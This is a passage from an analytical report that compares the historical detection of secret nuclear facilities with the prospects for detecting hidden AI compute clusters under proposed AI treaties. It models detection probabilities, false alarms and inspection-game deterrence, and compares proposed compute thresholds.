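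The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, later claimed that his analysts would soon have identified the reactor anyway. In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he pointed out that Syria laid pipes to the river that spring for a massive cooling system. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control expert who founded the site, found the account self-flattering. Even if Hayden was right, satellite images would have confirmed the reactor only about six years into the project and months before it could run.

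Open-source analysts had nothing on Al Kibar until the bombing led them to look in eastern Syria. In October 2007 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published satellite photographs of the site and cautiously supported the view that it had been a reactor, according to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. Other experts were skeptical, including the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). When news of the American photographs came out the following April, Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), "Well, finally, some evidence." Open-source analysts had found the building within weeks of the bombing, but six months later they still could not establish its purpose.

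The United States did better at spotting construction in Iran. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that American intelligence was monitoring work at Natanz during 2001 and that some people concluded Iran was doing something secret there. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the site in 2002. Hansen, who spent three decades in the US government, adds that until 2000 the United States did not know about Iran's growing cooperation with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in centrifuge technology.

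Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years and had waited until they were sure of its purpose. The IAEA later bought commercial satellite images that showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought the same images, but no open-source analyst appears to have identified Fordow as an enrichment plant before the governments announced it. Civilians found the tunnels within days of the announcement.

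In November 2010, North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, a modern uranium enrichment hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The United States had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium as early as 2002, but it isn't clear whether any government knew about this hall before North Korea revealed it. The hall was inside an existing building at Yongbyon, probably the most closely watched nuclear complex in the country, where international inspectors had been present until April 2009. A state that installed undeclared AI chips in a known data center would be hiding them in the same way.

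### Did civilians beat the Americans to China's silos?

People often cite China's missile silos as proof of what civilians can find. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short Chinese state media video to find a missile training area where workers were building silos under inflatable domes, which protected the silos from desert weather and hid them from satellites. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how his colleague Korda and others then looked for the same domes elsewhere and within a month found three fields with room for 320 silos. The first field to become public, near Yumen, had more than 100 domes about 3 kilometers apart. Arms Control Wonk (2021) dates the start of its construction to March 2020, though most of the work came after February 2021.

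American intelligence probably already knew about at least the first field, but no official account gives the date it found out. In 2018, about a year before Kristensen described the construction at the training area, the Pentagon reported that China seemed to be considering silos for its new DF-41 missile (Federation of American Scientists, *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*). In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" of China's nuclear forces was under way (*China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (2021)). Kristensen and other analysts took this to mean that he knew about the new sites. After civilians reported the second field, Richard's command said on social media that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along".

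Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* argues that the command probably knew long before and kept quiet to protect its sources. This is an inference from the government's better equipment, and some evidence contradicts it for the third field. Pentagon officials told The Washington Times in August 2021 that intelligence agencies had identified that field only in the past several weeks. The government may have been months ahead of the civilians on the first field and barely ahead on the last.

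The silos are therefore weak evidence that civilians can outdo a state, though they do show that civilians can keep up when a builder spaces hundreds of identical covers across open desert. China may also not have minded the discovery much, since it had no treaty duty to declare the silos and a visible deterrent can be useful.

### False alarms

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, near Yongbyon. Officials suspected a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea had promised in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, so a reactor there would have been a serious violation.

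Checking the suspected nuclear site at Geumchang-ri, North Korea, took nine months. Talks in November ended without acceptable terms for a visit, the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported. North Korea said it used the site to store food and demanded $300 million for access, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It eventually accepted food instead of money, and received 600,000 tons after the visit.

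Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999 and spent two days crisscrossing, measuring and filming the tunnels. They found almost nothing but bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

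The visits did not fully settle what North Korea had intended. State Department spokesperson James Rubin said the tunnels were at a stage when nobody would yet expect to see such equipment (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999)). Critics pointed out that North Korea could still convert them. Asked whether the suspicions had been founded, Rubin declined to judge the team's final findings and defended the visits as a way to gather information and deter future work (U.S. State Department). Still, the Americans had suspected a nuclear plant and found an empty tunnel. The satellite images had correctly shown digging but gave little indication of its purpose.

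The claims about Iraq in 2003 were a much larger false alarm. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Much of the nuclear case rested on thousands of aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while Energy Department experts thought, correctly, that they were more likely for artillery rockets.

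UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before the United States invaded the following March. They found no active weapons programs. Two weeks before the war, the IAEA's director reported that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. U.S. investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, contradicting prewar U.S. intelligence.

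Every main kind of source contributed to the error. Germany's intelligence service ran the defector Curveball, so the Americans could not easily judge whether he was honest. Hansen reports that the CIA's director admitted relying heavily on technical data and foreign services because his agency had too few sources of its own. A presidential commission found in 2005 that satellite images had also misled analysts, who thought activity at suspected chemical sites had increased. The agencies had started photographing those sites more often, which may have explained the whole apparent increase. An agency that began watching suspected AI clusters more closely could easily make the same mistake.

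The commission also attributed the error partly to analysts having badly underestimated Iraq in 1991. They were determined not to do so again, and they treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

### Insiders, images and time

Inside information mattered most in working out what a site was for. It identified Al Kibar, and the engineer who fled Iraq did much the same for the electromagnetic plants. At Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, an insider also corrected estimates of the scale. American officials considered it a probable weapons site by 1960, according to Hansen, but in the 1980s they still put Israel's arsenal at 20 to 30 weapons. Photographs that the former technician Mordechai Vanunu gave to a London newspaper in 1986 pointed to 100 to 200, perhaps three to ten times the American estimate.

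Insiders are also unreliable because nobody can count on one appearing. Iraq's program had some 27,000 employees, but foreign governments did not learn of the electromagnetic plants from any of them during nine years of work. If each employee had a 1-in-500 chance of talking each year, as in the earlier calculation for 500 people, it would have been nearly certain that someone would talk. Evidently fear, surveillance and ignorance of the wider project can make that chance much lower, or the people who talk may not reach the right agency. The defector's usefulness also depended on secrecy. When news of an Iraqi defector leaked in June 1991, American officials worried that Iraq would put its remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance (Los Angeles Times (1991)).

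Satellite images were good for finding and tracking construction, particularly after another source had narrowed the search area. They were much less useful for determining what a site was for, and builders who knew about the satellites could evade them. American intelligence saw India preparing nuclear tests in 1982 and 1995, and India called them off when it learned that the Americans knew. In 1998 India buried the cables at the same test site, worked at night or when no satellite was overhead, and returned its vehicles to the same parking places each morning. It also encrypted its messages, and the CIA had no source who knew of the plan. The Americans failed to anticipate the tests, although they had known about the site for 24 years. Some accounts say that satellites photographed unusual activity days before the tests and that analysts were slow to look at the images.

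The delays in the table range from about one year to nine. Iraq's is measured from the start of laboratory work and the others from the start of construction, so it isn't directly comparable. Still, the shortest delays were for large construction projects, at Natanz and in the Chinese desert. The longest were for Iraq, whose plants American analysts mistook for something else, and Syria, which disguised a single building.

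### The sites nobody has found

This table can include only sites that someone eventually found or revealed. States probably identified four of the six before the public knew about them, but their detection rate would be lower than two-thirds if other sites remain hidden. With six more hidden sites, for example, it would be four out of twelve. The delays in the table are also likely to be too short on average, because a site that has stayed hidden for 20 years would have the longest delay but isn't included.

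Hecker concluded that North Korea could not have built the Yongbyon hall so quickly without first running centrifuges somewhere else, which is good reason to think that at least one site is missing. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how twenty countries developed centrifuges and concludes that secret centrifuge programs are enormously difficult to detect.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures, while the IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. All the weapon programs behind those facilities ended or came to light before producing a bomb. This record is encouraging, but it covers only known attempts to cheat and reflects inspections and intelligence working together.

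Programs that came to light for reasons other than a successful search give a less biased picture. Iraq's became public after its defeat in the Gulf War, and South Africa's after a change of policy. President de Klerk announced in 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Soviet and American satellites had spotted a South African test site in 1977, and the Bush administration had warned about Iraq's nuclear ambitions before the war. In both cases, foreign governments suspected a weapons program but didn't know its main facts. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that states are better at suspecting a program than at finding all of it.

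Some successes are missing from the table too. A government that finds a site may watch it quietly for years, as the United States did at Fordow, and may never disclose it. Meanwhile, other states may not know about the site. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) reports that Israeli intelligence leaders were surprised in December 2003 to learn about the Libyan nuclear program that the Americans and British had uncovered. Soon afterward, Israeli analysts reported that Syria had a nuclear program too, but the head of their agency was skeptical. Undisclosed successes make states' detection record look worse than it is, but nobody can say whether they outnumber the sites that no state has found.

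### Would an AI cluster be easier or harder to find?

AI clusters give searchers much less time. Natanz was under construction in 2001, and Iran was still operating only slightly more than 160 centrifuges there in 2006. Governments that noticed the site early therefore had about five years to respond. A data center usually takes no more than half that time to plan and build, and its chips can start training a model soon after they arrive. Reusing an existing building can be even faster. xAI says it set up its first Colossus cluster, in a former factory, in 122 days. If a state recognized a site like that a year after work began, the cluster would have been running for about eight months.

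On the other hand, a large AI cluster uses far more electricity than a modern enrichment plant. Centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older gas diffusion method, so they release much less heat. MIT News' *Explained*, an interview with Kemp, calls heat the first clue to secret plutonium production, because reactors release a lot of it. It says this is partly why reactors are easier to find than enrichment plants. Like a reactor, a large cluster would release a lot of heat. The North Korean reactor that Al Kibar copied releases roughly 25 MW, about as much as 25,000 to 57,000 H100-equivalents at the power rates given earlier.

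That comparison favors the searcher only if the heat or power use leads to a correct identification. Al Kibar never ran, so nobody could detect its heat. Tarmiya's 175 MW substation could have supplied between 175,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, yet American analysts thought the site might be a missile factory. Satellites have improved greatly since 1991, but the analysts' mistake was about what the site was for. AI clusters would be harder to disguise than Tarmiya in one respect, because searchers already expect them to use a lot of power.

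Reactors and enrichment plants can also leave evidence that computers can't. Syria blew up what remained of Al Kibar, buried the debris and put a new building on top. IAEA inspectors still found particles of processed uranium there in 2008, and the agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Enrichment plants occasionally leak a gas that turns into a dust found only at uranium-processing sites, and Kemp hopes to build detectors sensitive enough to pick it up. Inspectors who reached an AI cluster after its owner had removed the chips would find power and cooling equipment, but no comparable evidence of what had been there.

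Moving chips is also easier than moving most nuclear equipment. In June 1991 Davis and Kay's team photographed crates at an Iraqi military base through a fence, then waited three days for permission to enter and found it empty. A few days later inspectors arrived at another site without notice, climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. They chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. 10,000 H100s fit in 1,250 servers weighing roughly 160 tonnes, or around ten truckloads. A host who delayed inspectors for three days could probably remove a cluster of that size.

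Undeclared AI clusters would be harder to tell apart from legal facilities than undeclared reactors were. Only North Korea had built a reactor of the Al Kibar type in the previous 35 years, so the photographs were enough to identify both the building's purpose and the likely helper. A photograph from inside an undeclared AI cluster would show racks of servers like those in thousands of legal data centers. To prove a violation, the source would also need to supply the chip type and count, or evidence that the state had not declared the building. Small clusters are more like hidden stocks of nuclear material. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* says a cheater would probably keep such stocks in something like an ordinary warehouse, where satellites would be unlikely to find them, and calls human intelligence the surest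 way to locate them. A small cluster would still have to get rid of far more heat than stored plutonium does.

Chip supply gives those searching for AI clusters their clearest advantage over those searching for nuclear facilities. Iraq could buy all the materials, machine tools and electronics for electromagnetic enrichment without export licenses, and Kemp argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Very few states can make advanced AI chips, so most would have to buy or smuggle them, which exposes them to the kind of investigation that brought down Khan's network. In 2000 the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman who worked with Khan. His information helped governments seize centrifuge parts on their way to Libya and gave them evidence about Iran, which had used the same supplier.

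This advantage is much smaller against a state that makes its own chips. According to MIT News, American intelligence agencies tracking North Korea relied largely on counting the imports they could observe, because they believed the country could not do advanced engineering by itself. An agency that only counted China's imports would miss the chips that Huawei makes.

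## How do better collection and deliberate concealment combine?

Nobody can turn the nuclear record into a detection rate, because it leaves out the sites that no state has found. A simple calculation can still show how a state's extra sources and a builder's concealment affect detection in opposite directions. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what analysts or governments can do.

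### Adding up the sources

Suppose a searcher has several sources, each with some chance of revealing a particular cluster within a year. If the sources succeed or fail independently, the cluster stays hidden only when all of them miss it, so the detection probability is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one source's chance of revealing the cluster.

Suppose a builder isn't hiding a cluster, and open-source analysts have a 70% chance of finding it through disclosure (everything that owners, officials and the press publish) and a 50% chance of finding it through satellite imagery. If these chances are independent, both methods miss the cluster 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5), so the analysts find it 85% of the time. If the builder hides the cluster, and the chances fall to zero for disclosure and 10% for imagery, the analysts find it only 10% of the time.

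A state searching for that hidden cluster has somewhat better images and three kinds of source that the analysts lack.

| Searcher and builder | Disclosure | Imagery | Human sources | Intercepts | Procurement records | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, builder not hiding | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | – | – | 85% |
| Analysts, builder hiding | 0 | 0.1 | – | – | – | 10% |
| State, builder hiding | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76% |
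| State with weak secret sources, builder hiding | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42% |
| State with strong human sources, builder hiding | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 88% |

The analysts' 85% overstates what the state achieves in two of these cases and slightly understates it in the case with strong human sources. Their 10% understates it in every case, because a state that can buy the same images should do at least as well as the analysts if it looks. Whether open-source results understate or overstate what states can detect therefore depends on the results in question. Almost everything analysts have published about AI clusters is of the kind behind the 85%.

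To beat 85%, the state has to make up for the loss of disclosure and for a lower chance of detection in images. In the 76% case, human sources, intercepts and procurement records together miss the cluster 29% of the time, almost exactly as often as disclosure did, so they fully replace what the builder stopped publishing. The whole gap between 76% and 85% comes from the images, where hiding has cut the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2.

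Better imagery alone would not be enough for a state with weak secret sources. To reach an 85% overall chance of detection, it would need a 0.79 chance from imagery against a builder who is trying to hide from cameras. If the chance from imagery stays at 0.2, the state could reach 85% with a chance of about 0.43 from each of its three secret sources, or with 0.3 each from intercepts and procurement and 0.62 from human sources.

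The answer also depends on how much of the analysts' success came from disclosure. If disclosure had only a 0.3 chance of revealing an open cluster, the analysts' detection rate would drop from 85% to 65%, and a state that finds 76% of hidden clusters would do better than they did. The more the civilian record depends on disclosure, the more likely it is to overstate what a state could detect of deliberately hidden clusters. The histories of individual finds suggest that the record depends heavily on disclosure.

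*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly suggests that open-source intelligence might be effective against rule-breakers who aren't being covert, and proposes human and signals intelligence for finding covert projects. It gives no detection rates for either approach.

Older arms control work also had few realistic inputs. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) notes that data on how well seismic networks recognize nuclear explosions came from tests that nobody had tried to conceal. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between detection and concealment technology, and assumes a 50% detection probability when the two are evenly matched. It sets another input to match the IAEA's target detection rate of roughly 90%, not a measured rate.

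O'Neill also reports that in 1979 American intelligence agencies rated a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation as "high confidence" and a 10% to 50% chance as "low". On that scale, none of the cases in the table would have rated high confidence, and the 42% case would have rated low.

### When sources fail together

The formula assumes that sources fail independently. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and electricity records independent, and physically they are. But the same builder decides how the building looks, where its power comes from, who works there and how to buy equipment, and a builder who is careful about one is probably careful about the rest.

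Suppose half of all hiders are careless and half are careful.

| Source | Careless hider | Careful hider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Human sources | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Intercepts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Procurement records | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **All four together** | **93%** | **42%** | **67%** |

Each source is as good on average as it was in the 76% case, yet the state now finds only 67% of hidden clusters. Two or three sources might expose the same careless hider, while a careful hider often gets past all four. An agency that measured each source separately and multiplied the miss rates would overestimate its detection rate.

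Even with no information about how the sources are related, the combined chance of detection can't be lower than the best single source's chance or higher than the sum of all the sources' chances. For the state with weak secret sources, the range is 20% to 50%, so the analysts' 85% overstates its ability. For the state in the 76% case, the range is 40% to 100%, so the same figure could overstate or understate its ability.

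One source can also make another more useful. A tip too vague to identify a cluster may still be enough to direct satellite analysts to the right place, as happened with Syria's reactor. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the IAEA demanded a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence from other states.

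Suppose a vague tip arrives 30% of the time and raises the chance that imagery finds the cluster from 20% to 70%. Imagery then works 35% of the time on average, and the overall chance of detection rises from 76% to 81%. But careful hiders also prevent tips. If a tip arrives 50% of the time for a careless hider and 10% for a careful one, the average chance of detection across both is 70%, only slightly above the 67% without tips.

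Hiding from one source occasionally makes a builder easier to detect through another. For example, a builder who stays off the power grid has to run generators. A calculation that treats the sources as independent then understates the chance of detection. A careful builder would try to avoid such trade-offs, but at 100 MW it might not have a choice.

### What finding nothing is worth

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. How much depends on the detection probability and on how likely a hidden cluster seemed beforehand. If q is the chance beforehand that a country has a hidden cluster, and there are no false alarms, the chance after an unsuccessful search is

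q × (1 − P) ÷ [q × (1 − P) + (1 − q)]

| Detection probability of the search | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 76% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 42% | 6% | 37% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |

The bottom row describes open-source analysts looking for a hidden cluster. If they find nothing, that is almost no evidence that there isn't one. An official who assumed that the analysts' 85% detection rate applied here would believe the risk had fallen from 10% to 1.6%, when it had only fallen to 9%.

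Allowing for a careful hider lowers the detection probability from 76% to 67%. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a hidden cluster exists is then 3.5% instead of 2.5%. If a cluster does exist and a year of searching has missed it, the hider is 89% likely to be the careful kind, because the careless kind would probably have been caught. A second year of equally good searching would therefore find the cluster only 47% of the time, compared with 67% in the first year.

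This helps separate what was reasonable from what was mistaken in the prewar judgments about Iraq, when analysts took missing evidence as a sign of good hiding. Finding nothing makes it more likely that any hider is good at hiding, but less likely that there is a hider, and in this model the overall risk always falls.

A treaty could also be designed to tolerate what a search misses. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips, takes this approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project expects the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheater is using the missing 1.5% to train dangerous military AI, calculates that this would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, and aims to end the agreement before then.

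The 98.5% is a share of chips, not a detection probability. The missing 1.5% of today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000, nearly four times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post, by a member of the project, says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain.

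### False alarms

O'Neill argues that no single number can describe a verification system, because a searcher could achieve a perfect detection rate by accusing everyone. A description needs at least two numbers, the chance of an accusation when the other side is cheating and the chance of one when it isn't. An inspecting government can usually miss less cheating only by making more false accusations, and vice versa.

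Adding sources raises both the chance of detecting a hidden cluster and the chance of a false accusation. Suppose each of the state's four sources has a 5% chance per year of pointing to a cluster in a country that has none. If the state makes an accusation whenever any source points to a cluster, it detects 76% of hidden clusters but also accuses 19% of innocent countries. It could instead wait until two sources agree.

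| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of an alarm if there is a hidden cluster | Chance of an alarm if there is none | Chance that an alarm is right, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | 76% | 19% | 31% |
| At least two sources | 35% | 1.4% | 73% |

A government that wants a strong public case before accusing a rival would tend to use the two-source rule, which more than halves its detection rate. The analysts' 85% figure doesn't account for this reduction. Epoch AI wasn't accusing Amazon of anything when it identified the company's buildings, and a mistake would only have required correcting a database.

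It makes more sense to use the one-source rule privately, to decide where to look next. A quiet year then becomes slightly weaker evidence of innocence, because the rule raises alarms about some innocent countries. The 2.5% in the earlier table rises to 3.1%.

Two sources that agree may not be independent. A single false tip about an AI cluster could mislead both imagery analysts and customs officers if they started from the same wrong address.

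Searching for individual sites produces more false leads than judging whole countries. Based on Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates of the number of data centers, a method that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones would produce about 3 to 13 false leads above 10 MW, which inspectors could visit, and 100 to 300 above 0.1 MW.

A hider can exploit the searcher's need to limit false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who must keep their false alarm rate below 5% while the host country can vary the distance between its reactor and their detector. The host can choose an arrangement that forces the inspectors to require the strongest possible evidence, which gives them the lowest chance of detecting a diversion. A state hiding an AI cluster might do something similar by placing it among many legal data centers,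 so that searchers would have to ignore all but very strong signals.

### When the builder decides whether to try

The calculations so far assume that the hidden cluster either exists or doesn't, but a government chooses whether to build it, based partly on its guess at the chance of being caught. Inspection games are mathematical models of this choice. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes them as games between an inspector and a party that may have an interest in breaking a rule. The analyst's aim in these games is to find an inspection scheme that will ideally lead that party to comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists tax audits and fare evasion as other uses.

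Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the idea to a pause in AI development. The main example uses illustrative payoffs for a country: 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for being caught in time for its rival to respond. A cheater therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. At that threshold, 68% of any attempts would still succeed, so detection that deters a government that weighs the odds correctly offers little protection against one that misjudges them and cheats anyway.

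On these payoffs, every state in the first table could deter a cheater if it had a year to respond, and the open-source analysts could not. But the rival has less time to respond later in the pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project needs less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the time available falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. If a state's chance of finding the cluster is spread evenly over the year, the 76% falls to 50% over 5.74 months and the 42% falls to 23%. The state with weak secret sources would no longer deter anyone. Avenhaus and Canty had already analyzed inspections in which it matters how soon the inspector detects a violation.

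Deterrence also changes who tries to hide a cluster. In 5.74 months the state would catch the careless hider 72% of the time and the careful hider 23% of the time. With Gan's 32% threshold, only the careful hider would go ahead, assuming both know their own odds. The state would then find 42% of actual hidden clusters within a year, compared with 67% if both kinds tried. A trial using randomly chosen hiders would overestimate the state's success because it would include careless hiders who would otherwise be deterred.

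Deterring only the careless countries barely changes the chance that a country is hiding a cluster after a search finds nothing. Suppose that 10% of countries would hide a cluster if nobody deterred them, half of them carelessly and half carefully. If all of them try, the chance that a country is hiding one after a year without a detection is 3.5%. If the careless half are deterred, it is 3.0%. Searchers would have caught nearly all of the careless ones anyway, so deterring them mostly avoids the crises that detection would cause.

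O'Neill's model shows why a good detection system might rarely have anything conclusive to report. In one example, a government replaces a system that catches 30% of violations and gives false alarms 20% of the time with one that catches 76% and gives false alarms 10% of the time. The chance that its rival cheats falls from 53% to 12%. Because cheating is so much rarer, an alarm from the new system means only a 50% chance that the rival is cheating, compared with 63% under the old one.

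But better detection doesn't always reduce cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the new system halves false alarms, from 20% to 10%, but detects only slightly more violations, 46% instead of 44%. The government therefore becomes more cautious about accusing its rival, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both governments still prefer the new system. A state with few false alarms about AI clusters might likewise become reluctant to accuse anyone without overwhelming proof, and its rival could exploit that.

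One possible remedy is for the inspecting government to announce in advance how much evidence will trigger an accusation. The game theorist Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that an inspector can benefit from committing openly to a strategy. O'Neill doubts that governments could make such a promise believable. To keep it, they would sometimes have to accuse a rival they thought was probably innocent, and perhaps wreck a treaty they wanted to preserve.

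An intelligence agency also has to divide its effort among countries. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) study how an inspector with fixed resources should divide them among several states, and the minimum resources needed to deter them all. On Gan's reasoning, an agency with an 88% chance of catching one country, far above the 32% needed to deter it, could move some of its analysts to a country where the chance was 20%. The division of effort that detects the most clusters may therefore differ from the one that deters the most governments.

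Builders may also choose hiding places because searchers consider them implausible. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear test. Some people doubted it was a test because the sea there was unusually rough, but O'Neill points out that an unlikely location might have made a tester more confident of escaping blame. In his model, raising the cost of cheating always makes cheating less likely, and the observer should then demand more evidence before accusing anyone. Because a seabed cluster would be very expensive, it is fair to think that few states would build one, but the few shipyards that could do so are still worth watching.

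## What do civilian successes show about verifying a treaty?

A government can sign a treaty without being able to catch every violation of it. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials argued about how much they needed to catch. In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that verification of the SALT II missile treaty was "adequate" if the United States could spot cheating on a scale that threatened its security, in time to respond. Reagan's officials thought "adequate" sounded lax and asked for "effective" verification instead. But Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, defined "effective" in nearly the same way during the 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said the United States should discover any militarily significant violation early enough to respond effectively and deny the other side any benefit from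 it.

To apply this standard, a government has to know how large a violation must be to matter and how long it would need to respond. The IAEA has figures for nuclear material. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. They aim to detect the diversion of plutonium already separated from spent fuel within a month.

Governments have not agreed on any such figures for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty discussed earlier, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The limit is deliberately cautious because, according to the draft's explanatory notes, nobody can predict what a new AI system will be able to do before it is trained.

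AI also makes it harder to deny a state the benefit of cheating. An illegal missile stays in its silo, where the other side can count it and build a counterweight, but the owner of a trained model can copy its files onto ordinary storage drives within hours. A rival who finds the cluster after training ends can stop the next run but probably can't undo the last one, so the time to respond runs out when training finishes.

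### Proposed limits and the detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the limits in eight proposals. Four give numbers, and two of those limit the speed of a single cluster. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban clusters above 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would ban those above 10<sup>20</sup>. Both would require licenses for much smaller clusters. The draft treaty has no upper limit on cluster size, but would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

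The number of chips these limits allow depends on the number format used to count operations. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the convention used so far, but half as many on 16-bit numbers. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by the 16-bit figure. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify in their table which format the other two proposals assume, so the table below shows both.

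| Rule | Operations per second | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, ban | 10<sup>20</sup> | 50,500 | 101,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10<sup>19</sup> | 5,100 | 10,100 |
| Aguirre, license | 10<sup>18</sup> | 510 | 1,010 |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | 10<sup>17</sup> | 51 | 101 |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | – | 16 | 16 |

Only Aguirre's ban has a threshold clearly above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the level below which satellite searches may start to fail even when nobody is hiding. The threshold for the ban in *A Narrow Path* is at that level on one reading and half of it on the other. The thresholds for the licensing and monitoring rules are far lower.

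The detection floor is a level of electrical power, about 10 MW, so a cluster of a given computing capacity gets closer to it as chips become more efficient. At the 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would draw only 22 MW if the limit is counted in 8-bit operations. If chips needed less than 0.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the cluster would draw less than 10 MW.

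A rule can still be useful if it covers clusters too small to detect. By Nitze's standard, missing a small unlicensed cluster is acceptable if it couldn't do much harm before someone noticed. The draft treaty's notes use this reasoning to justify the limit of 16, since a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It matters more how large a cluster has to be to finish a banned run before anyone can respond.

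### How long a banned training run takes

The time a training run takes is

T = C ÷ (n × s × u)

where C is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of H100-equivalents, s is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and u is utilization, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The table assumes a utilization of 40%. The last column gives the smallest cluster that could finish in a year.

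| Banned above | Proposals | Time on 100,000 | Time on 10,000 | Time on 1,000 | Finishes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 4.8 months | 4 years | 40 years | 40,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4.8 months | 400 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Draft treaty | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 15 days | 40 |

The 10<sup>25</sup> limit comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

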